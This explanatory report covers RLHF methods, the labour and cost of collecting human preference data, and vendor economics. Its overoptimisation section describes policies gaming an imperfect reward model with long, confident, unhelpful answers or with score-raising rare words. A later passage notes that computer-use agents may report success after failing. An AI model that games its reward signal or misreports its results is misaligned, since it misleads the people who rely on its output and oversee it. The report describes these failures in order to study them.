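# Human feedback for reinforcement learning: what it costs to collect at scale, and whether what is learned carries over to new users

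## How does a system learn from human feedback, and what would have to scale?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function that scores each action, and the system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. For many goals, such as giving a helpful answer or doing a clean backflip, nobody knows how to write that function, but most people can compare two attempts and pick the better one. RLHF trains the system on those choices instead. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern method to 2011, when two groups independently proposed learning from preferences between behaviours.

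The method became famous with ChatGPT. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that it is now one of several stages in training a language model. Developers also train models to imitate example answers, and they use reinforcement learning on problems, such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. Human preferences matter most where no such check exists, above all in the style and tone of a response.

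Annotators, who are usually paid, supply the judgments used in training, and most of the finished system's users are not among them. The method therefore has to scale in two ways. The supply of judgments has to keep up with the systems that need them, and what a system learns from a small group of annotators has to suit a much larger group of users.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

A developer starts with a language model that can already follow simple instructions. The developer gives it a prompt and samples two responses, and an annotator marks the better one. That judgment is called a comparison, and a collection of comparisons is called preference data. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to score responses so that the ones annotators chose score higher than the ones they rejected. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a new final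 layer that outputs a single number.

After that, the original model becomes the policy, the rule that turns a prompt into a response. It writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. No annotator takes part in this step. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the process for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method many others copied. Annotators ranked outputs for 33,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning then used 31,000 prompts without human labels.

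The link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose A scores 3 and B scores 2. The gap is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that annotators will choose A 73% of the time. With a gap of 0 it predicts an even split, and with a gap of 3 it predicts 95%. Because the predictions depend only on the gap, adding 100 to every score would not change them, and a score of 3 has no meaning on its own.

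To fit the scores, the developer minimises a loss over all the comparisons:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator picks A and 1.31 if the annotator picks B. Each comparison pushes the gap towards the annotator's choice, and the size of the push equals the probability that the reward model gave to the other choice. The push is therefore 0.27 after a pick of A and 0.73 after a pick of B. Over many comparisons of the same pair, the pushes cancel out when the predicted probability matches the observed share of picks, so the gap settles at 1 if 73% of the picks go to A. This holds whether every annotator sometimes picks A and sometimes B, or most always pick A and the rest always pick B.

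When the policy trains against these scores, the usual objective has a second term:

average reward − β × (divergence from the starting model).

The divergence here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed. If the policy always gives a response that the starting model gave one time in a hundred, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6. The developer sets the constant β, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model. In some experiments, researchers instead set a maximum divergence, called the divergence budget, and look for the best policy within it.

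A shortcut came with *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). The objective above has a known best solution, in which the reward of a response equals β times the logarithm of a ratio, the policy's probability of that response over the starting model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so that term cancels. Putting the ratio into the Bradley–Terry loss in place of the scores gives

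loss = −log sigmoid(β log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)]),

where π is the policy and π₀ the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises this loss on the comparisons themselves, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Lambert considers it the place where most practitioners should start, though he notes that several controlled comparisons put it slightly behind reinforcement learning. What DPO saves is computing and engineering. It needs comparisons just as the longer route does, and in its plain form it cannot learn from a prompt for which nobody has compared the responses.

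### The 2017 experiments

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to deep neural networks, using seven Atari games and eight simulated-robot tasks. The researchers hid the true score from the learning agent. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then compared pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. They could prefer a clip, call a tie or skip the pair, and took three to five seconds on average. The researchers trained the reward model and the policy at the same time. Because people sometimes make mistakes even on easy pairs, they assumed that 10% of the answers were random, which caps the predicted preference for either clip at 95%, however large the difference in predicted reward.

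| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated-robot tasks | 700 per task | Close to training on the true reward |
| Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning on most games, short of the true reward on several |
| Backflips by the "Hopper" robot | 900 | Repeated flips with upright landings |
| "Half-Cheetah" robot moving on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour of feedback |
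| Keeping level with other cars in the game Enduro | About 1,300 | Learned, with lapses when the background changed |

The last three behaviours, which had no reward function to begin with, make a stronger case for the method, but that evidence is less controlled because the researchers gave the feedback themselves. Each curve for human feedback on the standard tasks comes from a single run. On most of the games, human labels did about as well as, or slightly worse than, the same number of labels computed from the true score. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level on human feedback, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, human feedback beat ordinary training on the true score, since contractors tended to reward any progress towards overtaking a car, and an agent exploring at random seldom overtakes one.

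This took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time per task. The agents needed far more experience than a person could watch, so earlier schemes, in which a person rewarded the agent as it acted, did not extend to such problems. With a learned reward, people judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions (about 0.1% according to the abstract on the conference's page), and the reward model scored the rest by generalising from the clips people had seen. Kaufmann and colleagues describe this as a form of semi-supervised learning, in which the labelled behaviour trains the reward model and the unlabelled behaviour still improves the policy.

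Christiano and colleagues estimated the saving at a factor of roughly 1,000 and saw little point in going much further. Five thousand labels took about five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. Labeling costs are this close to computing costs only when a person can judge each clip at a glance, not when someone has to read and perhaps check a pair of long answers. Even for simulated robots, Cao, Wong and Lin (2020) considered thousands of judgments a burden in *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They suspected that tired annotators make more mistakes but did not measure this.

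### Why old judgments lose their value

When Christiano and colleagues used only comparisons from the beginning of training, the agent performed badly. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it played endless identical volleys. The reward model had been fitted to the clumsy play of an untrained agent. Once the policy changed, the model had to score situations that no annotator had judged, and those scores were unreliable. In the main experiments, annotators therefore compared clips of the agent's latest behaviour.

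On-policy preference data are comparisons of outputs from the current model or a close relative of it. For language models, collecting them means going back to the annotators as the model improves. Ouyang and colleagues describe a repeatable process in which new comparisons of outputs from the current best policy are used to train a new reward model and then a new policy, although in practice most of their comparisons came from the earlier, supervised models. How strictly preference data must be on-policy is unsettled. Lambert reports evidence that on-policy data matter for effective training, but also describes two 2025 models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, whose developers paired responses from a large Qwen model with responses from a tiny one. The theory behind that choice is that the contrast between the paired responses matters more than which model wrote them. If this holds widely, preference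 data would stay useful for longer than the Pong result suggests.

A second difficulty, overoptimisation, remains even with fresh data. A reward model scores some responses wrongly. Training moves the policy towards whatever scores highest, and the longer it continues, the more of the top scores result from the reward model's errors. The policy may start to give long, confident answers that help nobody, or repeat rare words that happen to raise the score. Lambert distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. In overoptimisation, the policy keeps improving on a measure that is itself inaccurate.

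To see when a policy's reward score stops tracking its true quality, a researcher needs to know the true score. Researchers often use a gold reward model, a large model that stands in for human judgment and labels the comparisons used to train a smaller reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarises the best-known result of this kind, from Gao and colleagues in 2023. As the policy diverges from its starting point, the gold score at first rises with the square root of the divergence, so doubling the gain takes four times the divergence. Past a certain point, the gold score falls while the smaller model's score keeps rising, which is the reason to set a divergence budget, a limit on how far the policy can move. Aouad and colleagues add that the right budget depends on how many comparisons were used to train the reward model, and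 that with few comparisons the policy has to stop early.

Researchers at Anthropic found a similar pattern in preference data without a gold model. According to Lambert, they split their data in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a policy against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, the policy's gains no longer showed up on the other reward model. This check catches errors caused by too few comparisons, but it would miss a taste that runs through the whole dataset, since both reward models would learn it.

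### New prompts, new annotators, new users

Papers on reward models often use the word "generalisation" without specifying what the model generalises to. The easiest kind to test is generalisation to new prompts. Ouyang and colleagues took their test prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training, but their own annotators judged the answers, so the test did not measure whether the model suited those customers' preferences. The theory of Aouad and colleagues likewise has a parameter for how far comparisons made for one prompt help with another, but it assumes a single true reward for everybody, so it cannot address differences between people's judgments.

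New prompts can be hard for reward models even when no new users are involved. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) wrote prompts that each call for a different kind of response, so that exactly one of several candidates fits, and tested 24 reward models on them. The best model picked the fitting response 49.27% of the time, even though the preference was in the prompt.

A reward score predicts the choices of a particular group of people. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) defines a higher score as meaning that the raters who produced the data are more likely to prefer the response. Finding out whether other people would prefer it requires held-out annotators, whose judgments are used only for testing. Ouyang and colleagues ran such a test, which they call preliminary, and their held-out annotators preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate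 as the annotators who had supplied its training data. This result is reassuring but limited, because GPT-3 had not been trained to follow instructions, and people with quite different tastes could agree that it was worse.

Even a held-out annotator judges answers to someone else's question. A user knows why they asked the question, sees where the conversation leads, and may care about things that no instruction sheet mentions. Generalisation to new users who judge their own conversations is therefore the hardest of these to establish, and the closest to what a deployed system has to do. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing it. In that study, 530 people held their own conversations with four models, without knowing which was which, and judged the results. All 530 had given preference ratings two years before, and two of the four models had trained on the dataset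 containing those ratings, so only the conversations were new. For a new user, the study's personalised model falls back on a generic profile learned from everyone in the training data.

Lambert lists as an open problem whether the person who writes a prompt should also compare the answers. That person knows best what they wanted, but may also prefer an answer because it flatters them.

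## How much human work goes into one round of training?

The Atari agents of 2017 needed about five hours of human judgment per game. Language models have needed thousands of hours, because people judge more outputs and take longer over each one. The basic sum is

hours = comparisons × annotators per comparison × minutes per judgment ÷ 60.

At 10 minutes each, 100,000 comparisons take about 16,700 hours, or more than eight years for one person working 2,000 hours a year. If three annotators judge every pair, as some recent projects require, the total rises to 50,000 hours, or 25 person-years. With one annotator and one minute per pair, the same 100,000 comparisons take less than one person-year. Both rates occur in practice, so estimating the labour requires knowing what people were comparing as well as how many comparisons they made.

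### What the documented projects collected

Lambert calls collecting preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. Some of the fullest descriptions come from OpenAI's early projects. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used 64,832 comparisons to train a model that summarised Reddit posts. The summaries were only a few dozen words long, yet the training set took thousands of annotator hours and a good deal of the researchers' time. A thousand hours would allow a little under a minute per comparison, so the average was probably two minutes or more.

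A year later, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained a model to search the web and write answers with references. Annotators spent roughly 3,600 hours making 21,548 comparisons, at about 10 minutes each. They also spent roughly 1,550 hours on 6,209 demonstrations, each of which took about 15 minutes and involved using the browser to answer a question themselves. The project had 56 contractors, but five of them supplied around half the data. InstructGPT had about 40 contractors, who ranked responses to its 33,000 prompts.

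For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 batches, or about 100,000 per batch. For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, chose between two responses, and marked how much better the chosen one was. This would have taken about 23,600 hours, or nearly 12 person-years, at one minute per comparison, and 118 person-years at WebGPT's 10 minutes.

NVIDIA collected fewer comparisons and asked for more work on each. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 40,476 samples, each judged independently by three to five people. That makes 121,000 to 202,000 judgments, not counting discarded samples. More than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions took part. NVIDIA asked them to rate both responses on five scales, justify each response's helpfulness score in 50 to 250 words, and explain their preference in 10 to 50 words. They could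 check facts with a search engine but could not use a language model.

### Why a ranking is worth less than its comparisons

InstructGPT's annotators did not judge one pair at a time. To collect comparisons faster, Ouyang and colleagues showed them between four and nine responses to the same prompt and asked for a ranking. A ranking of K responses contains

K(K − 1)/2

comparisons, because each response forms a pair with K − 1 others, and counting them this way includes every pair twice. Four responses give 6 comparisons, and nine give 36. The 33,000 prompts therefore yielded somewhere between 198,000 and 1.19 million comparisons. The saving in reading time is large, since an annotator reads nine responses instead of the 72 that would appear in 36 separate pairs.

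The 36 comparisons from a ranking of nine responses are less useful than 36 independent ones. If an annotator ranks A above B and B above C, we already know that A ranks above C, so the eight comparisons between neighbours determine the other 28. There are 362,880 ways to order nine responses, so one ranking carries at most about 18.5 bits of information, where a bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Thirty-six independent comparisons could carry up to 36 bits. The comparisons from a ranking also share a prompt and an annotator, so if the annotator misunderstands the prompt, all of them can be affected.

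When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, because each response could appear in as many as eight separate updates. They fixed this by processing all the comparisons for a prompt together and averaging the loss over them. This also saved computing, because the reward model scored each response only once.

The number of prompts is a better guide to the size of InstructGPT's dataset than the number of comparisons. The dataset has at most 1.19 million comparisons, which looks close to the Llama 2 total, but Meta's annotators made a separate choice for each comparison. Meta preferred to collect single pairs of responses because this allowed a greater variety of prompts.

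### Screening, calibration and review

The time annotators spend on each pair is only part of the labour. Before hiring at scale, Stiennon and colleagues made many comparisons themselves, discussed disagreements with a few early annotators, and wrote instructions for the rest. New annotators received paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some pairs, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the people who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough, and later dismissed the weakest performers.

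Harder material requires stricter screening of annotators. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), a study of long research reports, used 16 annotators who all had at least a master's degree and had shown in an interview that they could read analytical text critically in both Chinese and English. HelpSteer3's vendors required a relevant degree for science questions and work experience in software engineering for code. Such preparation is most worthwhile when each annotator stays for a long time. HelpSteer3's published samples contain only 20 to 30 judgments per annotator, while WebGPT's five busiest contractors must have completed well over 2,000 tasks each.

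Researchers also use some of the judgments for checking. Nakano and colleagues completed around 100 comparisons themselves and gave the same ones to every annotator, which at 10 minutes each is about 17 hours of work per person. They also kept about a quarter of all their comparisons for evaluation. In the summarisation project, Stiennon and colleagues drew 10–20% of each annotator's questions from a shared pool to measure agreement. They also worried that annotators' standards might drift over the months, so they put the same kind of comparison into most batches to see whether people's choices changed. The results stayed roughly constant.

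Instructions can make each judgment take longer without adding anything to the training data. WebGPT's full procedure had seven steps. Annotators read both answers, rated how far they could trust the references, marked how well the sources supported each claim, and compared the answers on several counts before giving a final verdict. For most of the project, this procedure was required for only 10% of comparisons. The reward model was trained on the final verdict alone, and adding some of the other information did not significantly improve it. The detailed steps were meant to make the verdicts more careful, and may have done so.

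To handle disagreement among annotators, Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings closest to one another and dropped the sample if even those were more than two points apart. This takes no extra human time, but it discards work people have already done. It also guarantees that the remaining ratings look consistent.

In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) instead used people to judge whether AI agents had completed tasks on a computer. They wanted reliable verdicts against which to test AI judges. Three annotators judged each of 1,128 recorded runs and wrote down their reasons. The annotators disagreed on 282 runs, which two senior reviewers then examined together. The reviewers discarded 109 runs with quality problems, leaving 1,019. They also reviewed 373 difficult candidates and found 18 wrong verdicts.

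A test set needs this much care because every wrong label distorts the results. The case for such care is weaker for training data. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority choice of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but they usually paid for one judgment per pair to cover more pairs. Removing low-confidence judgments, or annotators who often disagreed with others, did not help their reward model and generally made it worse. Wang and colleagues made the opposite choice five years later, and credit their strict recruitment and filtering for the dataset's high consistency. Their items were longer and more technical than Reddit summaries, so a single annotator could miss more.

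### Six weeks of deliveries

Most developers buy preference data from companies that recruit and manage annotators. Lambert describes a typical smaller contract as lasting six weeks, with weekly deliveries. Before it starts, the developer and the vendor agree on detailed instructions that cover unusual cases. By then, the developer also needs working training and evaluation software and a running model to supply responses for people to compare.

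The developer spends the early weeks mostly checking the first batches, telling the vendor what is wrong with them, and narrowing down what it wants. It can expect to throw out a larger share of these batches than of later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, it hopes to see the data improving its model. Lambert warns that this often depends on experience. A developer doing this for the first time may reach the final weeks without any clear improvement and have to keep collecting comparisons of responses from models it has little confidence in.

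The deadline determines how many people the vendor needs. To finish the 16,700 hours from the earlier example in six weeks, about 70 people would have to work full time. With three annotators per pair, it would take more than 200. Vendors plan their workforces weeks or months ahead, and a developer who wants specialists in mathematics or coding has to book them well in advance. If the model is late, the developer can't always postpone the annotators' work.

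A delay matters because preference data become outdated as the policy changes, as they did for the Pong agent. Meta's team observed that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when this happens, so before each new round of tuning for Llama 2, they collected comparisons of responses from the latest versions of the model.

A reward model can do badly on unfamiliar comparisons. In Meta's tests, a publicly available reward model from the Open Assistant project agreed with annotators on 67.7% of comparisons in Anthropic's helpfulness dataset but only 53.8% in Meta's own, where guessing would score 50%. Meta's own helpfulness reward model scored 63.2% on the same data. Meta's annotators also had different guidelines and often compared two very similar responses, so the change of model explains only part of the gap.

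Comparisons from earlier rounds still have some use. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training, with new comparisons in each. Meta trained the reward model on everything it had collected so far, but used only the latest batches for direct preference optimisation (DPO). A plausible reason is that a reward model can learn from an old pair that people dislike evasive answers, for example, and apply this to new responses. DPO directly changes the probabilities of the two responses in the pair, which may do little good if the current model would no longer write either.

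Even so, a developer who trains in several rounds has to pay for new judgments each time, and some will arrive too late or fit too poorly to be useful. Lambert thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on preference data that never reach their final models.

### Why each judgment takes longer

A single judgment takes anywhere from a few seconds to most of an hour. The quickest are those where people can see everything they need at a glance. Participants in *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026) chose between paintings in less than half the time they needed to rate a single painting. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) asked 12 people to compare short videos of a robot arm picking up a can. The task had only 36 pairs and took about 15 minutes altogether, but participants still overlooked details, had trouble settling on criteria and found it hard to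 stay focused.

Text takes longer to judge. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) timed 21 people judging chatbot responses, excluding idle pauses of more than 30 seconds. Asking people to explain their reasoning aloud afterwards added about five minutes per item. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), some annotators took almost four times as long as others to compare two stories.

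Expert material takes even longer to judge. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, had five specialists, four of them with doctorates, rank sets of three AI-written reports on scientific questions. *JudgmentBench* (2026) covers legal work, including some documents more than 100 pages long.

| What people judged | Time per judgment | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
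| Two paintings | 11 seconds | Measured average | *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* |
| Two videos of a robot arm | 26 seconds | Total time divided by pairs | Lyu and colleagues |
| Chatbot responses | 56–57 seconds | Measured average | *PERSONAJUDGE* |
| Two stories | 2–7 minutes | Range of annotators' medians | *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* |
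| Two answers with web references | 10 minutes | Reported average | Nakano and colleagues |
| Two research reports | 10–15 minutes | Guideline | *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* |
| Legal work | Up to 20 minutes | Guideline | *JudgmentBench* |
| Three research reports, ranked | 45–50 minutes | Reported average | Hwang and colleagues |
| One agent's run on a computer | 47 minutes | Total time, including review, divided by runs kept | Sun and colleagues |

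The guidelines show how much annotator time a project was prepared to pay for, which may be less than a careful judgment takes. *JudgmentBench* told its annotators to stop at 20 minutes even if they felt they needed longer, and to skim or search the longest documents. The research-report study also set a minimum time, flagging any pair that an annotator finished in under three minutes.

Part of the increase comes from having more to read. In HelpSteer2, NVIDIA's previous dataset, the conversation and the two responses averaged about 3,700 characters. In HelpSteer3 they averaged 6,000, and 7,500 for coding tasks. For code, the annotator also has to work out what the program will do, and perhaps run it, because a change of a few lines can break something in another file. Factual reports are similarly hard to judge. WebGPT's annotators needed 10 minutes even though the model supplied its sources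 and they weren't expected to do their own research.

Better models also make the choice harder. As Llama 2 improved, annotators rated the difference as negligible or said they were unsure for a growing share of the pairs in each batch. Judgments on close pairs are less reliable. Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of the pairs where they had marked one response "significantly better", but on only 54.7% of those in the closest category. Better tools can help annotators notice small differences, but they may not save time. Lyu and colleagues built an interface that highlighted important moments in the robot videos, and people using it judged more consistently but took longer.

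When an agent acts over many steps, it may be unclear what to compare. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Team, 2022) describes an agent trained to follow spoken-style instructions in a simulated house. Two five-minute sessions could involve different rooms, conversations and tasks, so asking which was better made little sense. Instead, annotators watched one session at a time and marked the moments when the agent made progress or a mistake. The researchers turned these marks into comparisons between earlier and later points in the same session. Annotators made 5.1 million marks in 364,690 sessions, about 14 per session. The recordings would take 30,000 hours to watch once at normal speed, although annotators could skip through them.

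Runs by computer-use agents take even more checking. The runs in OSReward had up to 100 steps, and annotators had to look at every screenshot, action and written thought, since an agent may report success when it has failed. Annotation and review took roughly 800 hours for the 1,019 runs that remained. At that rate, 100,000 judgments would take about 78,500 hours, or 39 person-years. Sun and colleagues used AI models to make the nearly 100,000 judgments they needed to train their own reward models.

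## What does the feedback cost, and who supplies it?

The cost of human feedback depends on how long people work, what they are paid, and the markup charged by the company that recruits them. Developers seldom publish the pay or the markup, so outsiders have to rely on a few disclosed totals, leaked financial documents and job advertisements.

### The price of one label

*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that human feedback costs $1.30 to $1.55 per sample, and its experiments use $1.30 to compare human and AI labels bought with the same budget. The estimate is based on a 2022 Anthropic project in which Ganguli and colleagues paid crowdworkers at least $60,000. That works out to $1.54 per sample for the roughly 39,000 samples in their paper, or $1.33 for the roughly 45,000 in the public release.

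At $1.30 each, 100,000 comparisons would cost $130,000, and the 1.4 million that Meta collected for Llama 2 would cost $1.8 million. Both totals are probably too low. The $60,000 was a minimum, and the estimate covers only annotators' pay, not the vendor's share, recruitment and training, the researchers' time, or the computing needed to produce the responses being judged. The crowdworkers in the Anthropic project also had an unusual job, since they chatted with a model and tried to provoke harmful replies.

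Banerjee and colleagues present the figure as a plausible price for commissioning data of this type and scale today, not as the cost of any particular dataset. NVIDIA almost certainly paid far more for HelpSteer3, because at $1.30 per sample the whole dataset would have cost about $53,000, or at most 43 cents for each of its detailed written judgments.

For a specific project, a better estimate is

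price per sample = (minutes per judgment ÷ 60) × hourly pay × annotators per sample ÷ share of the price that reaches annotators.

Vendors usually keep their markup secret, but one vendor's finances have leaked. Mercor, a San Francisco company, recruits professionals to produce training data for AI developers. The Information obtained a financial document about the company in July 2026, and *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026) gives the main figures from its report in Chinese. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, so a buyer pays roughly $1.50 for every dollar they earn.

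The hourly pay figures come from AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks the main platforms' public job listings. For mathematics and science work open to US residents, the median advertised rate was $90 an hour in the four weeks to 4 December 2026. One platform, IXO, advertised a median of $141 an hour for law. The table combines these rates with Mercor's two-thirds share and assumes $20 an hour for non-specialist work.

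| Judgment | Hourly pay | Annotators | Pay per sample | Price to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat responses, 1 minute | $20 | 1 | $0.33 | $0.50 |
| Long answers, 10 minutes | $20 | 1 | $3.33 | $5.00 |
| Mathematics or science, 10 minutes | $90 | 1 | $15.00 | $22.50 |
| Mathematics or science, 10 minutes | $90 | 3 | $45.00 | $67.50 |
| Legal documents, 20 minutes | $141 | 1 | $47.00 | $70.50 |

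The $1.30 estimate corresponds to about four minutes of work at $20 an hour, before the vendor's fee. The estimate is reasonable for comparing ordinary chatbot answers, but a buyer who needs specialists can expect to pay ten to fifty times as much.

### Contracts and revenue

Lambert puts the cost of a smaller, six-week contract at about $500,000. If two-thirds of that goes to annotators at $20 an hour, it pays for about 16,700 hours of work, enough for 100,000 comparisons at 10 minutes each. At $90 an hour, it pays for about 3,700 hours, enough for about 22,000 comparisons.

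New customers may not get ordinary terms from data vendors. According to Lambert, vendors have trouble organising enough people, and they give priority to customers with large budgets or with names that will help attract others. They often discount the first batches to win repeat business. Some have delivered what they promised only after a customer threatened legal or financial action. Their standard terms often forbid customers from releasing the results openly. These are one practitioner's observations, but they help explain why so little human preference data is public.

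*You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), an investigation for The Verge and New York magazine, describes data companies competing for eight-figure contracts from the largest buyers, about half a dozen AI developers. In China, people in the industry told 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) that a single record of a user's behaviour in an app can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440), and a complete recording of someone carrying out a work task for around 10,000 yuan (nearly $1,500). An order for 10,000 of the cheaper records would cost between $1.5 million and $4.4 million. These records are demonstrations of how people work and contain no comparisons, but the same customers buy both kinds of data from the same budgets.

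Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and about 91% of it came from developers of general-purpose AI models. In June it was earning at a rate of $2 billion a year. In November it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, its chief executive announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026). Scale AI, an older rival, had revenue of about $870 million in 2024 and expected $2 billion in 2025, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* (Zhu and Kang).

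Mercor expects to keep a larger share of what its customers spend. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. The company expects 46% next year and 56% by 2030, 茄子 reports. At 56%, contractors would get at most 44 cents of each dollar a customer spends. Part of the increase would come from selling other products, including simulated software in which AI agents can practise, so contractors' hourly pay need not fall.

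### Does human data cost more than computing?

Zhu and Kang estimate that data labelling cost 3.1 times as much as the computing used to train leading models in 2024. For the labelling cost, they added up revenue estimates for the major labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox. For the computing cost, they added up the figures reported for six models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 2.

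The two totals differ in what they cover. The revenue is for every kind of human data and comes from all of the companies' customers, including any who had nothing to do with those six models. The computing total covers only the final training run of each model. It excludes earlier experiments, abandoned runs and the cost of building data centres. Zhu and Kang acknowledge that they count only marginal costs, but a developer dividing a research budget has to pay for the experiments too.

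OpenAI's figures suggest a very different ratio. The company expected to spend over $9 billion on training in 2025 and perhaps $19 billion in 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*. Its internal documents forecast that acquiring training data would cost $500 million in one year, and the company expected that cost to fall (PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*). Training would therefore cost 18 or 38 times as much as data, depending on which year the data forecast refers to. "Training data" may include licences for books and news as well as people's work, in which case the gap for human feedback is even wider. OpenAI may also record some payments to annotators under another heading, but these are probably not large enough to change the ratio from 18 to 1 to 1 to 3.

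Zhu and Kang's growth figure is less reliable than their ratio. They report that labelling costs grew by a factor of 88 between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs grew by a factor of 1.3. They attribute this largely to Mercor, which reportedly went from $1 million to $100 million in annualised revenue faster than any company before it, and they don't expect such growth to continue. The companies' combined revenue can't have grown 88-fold. Scale AI alone took $870 million in 2024. If no other company had earned anything, 88-fold growth would put the 2023 total at about $10 million, and Scale AI was already far bigger than that. The figure looks more like an average of the companies' growth rates, which one very small company can dominate. If one firm grows from $1 million to $100 million and another from $500 million to $1 billion, their average growth factor is 51, but their combined revenue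 has little more than doubled.

Zhu and Kang also estimate data costs for two models whose developers published both the computing cost and the amount of data. The reinforcement learning for MiniMax-M1 used about $500,000 of computing and 140,000 samples. At an assumed $100 per sample, the data would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing. For SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, the computing cost $360, and they estimate that the 600 annotations cost $60,000, or 167 times as much.

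The comparison depends heavily on the assumed price of $100 per sample. For MiniMax-M1, human data would cost more than computing at any price above $3.57 per sample. At Banerjee and colleagues' price of $1.30, the 140,000 samples would cost $182,000, well under half the computing bill. A price of $100 is believable if a professional spends an hour or more writing a hard problem with a checkable answer, which such training often requires, but it is far too high for a comparison between two chatbot answers. The MiniMax-M1 figure is also an estimate of what the data would have cost if people had labelled it, not a record of money spent. Both examples leave out the cost of pretraining the base model, which is usually the most expensive step.

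In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about InstructGPT, writing that the cost of making the model follow people's intentions was modest compared with pretraining. Supervised training and reinforcement learning for their largest models took about 65 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3. They described the total cost of data collection and all computing as a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on GPT-3.

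Dzieza reports that around the start of 2025, people in the industry began to worry that training on graded answers produced chatbots that sounded clever but were too unreliable to be useful. Programming was an exception, because a computer can check whether code works. AI companies therefore began paying professionals in other fields to write rubrics, which are detailed criteria for good work. A developer can reuse a rubric to grade many responses, but each one takes a person several hours to write. At $90 an hour, a rubric that takes three hours costs $270, while a one-minute comparison at $20 an hour costs 33 cents.

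Spending on computing has also grown enormously, so the bill for human work can grow much larger without becoming a much larger share of the total. The evidence suggests that human data can cost more than the final training run of a particular model, especially when the run is small and experts write the problems, but that it remains a small part of a leading developer's total spending on training. A university group or small company that fine-tunes an existing model pays for little computing and gets no discount on annotators, so human data takes a larger share of its spending.

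### From outsourced labelling to professional work

Early in the AI boom, vendors such as Scale AI hired contractors in poorer countries for fairly simple labelling, according to TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*. The best-known case is from Kenya. In January 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in Time that the outsourcing firm Sama had paid workers there between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, after tax, to label passages describing violence, hate speech and sexual abuse for OpenAI. Workers told him the material had left them distressed. OpenAI's contracts set a rate of $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also had to cover managers, quality checks and other costs. The workers took home about 11% to 16% of that rate.

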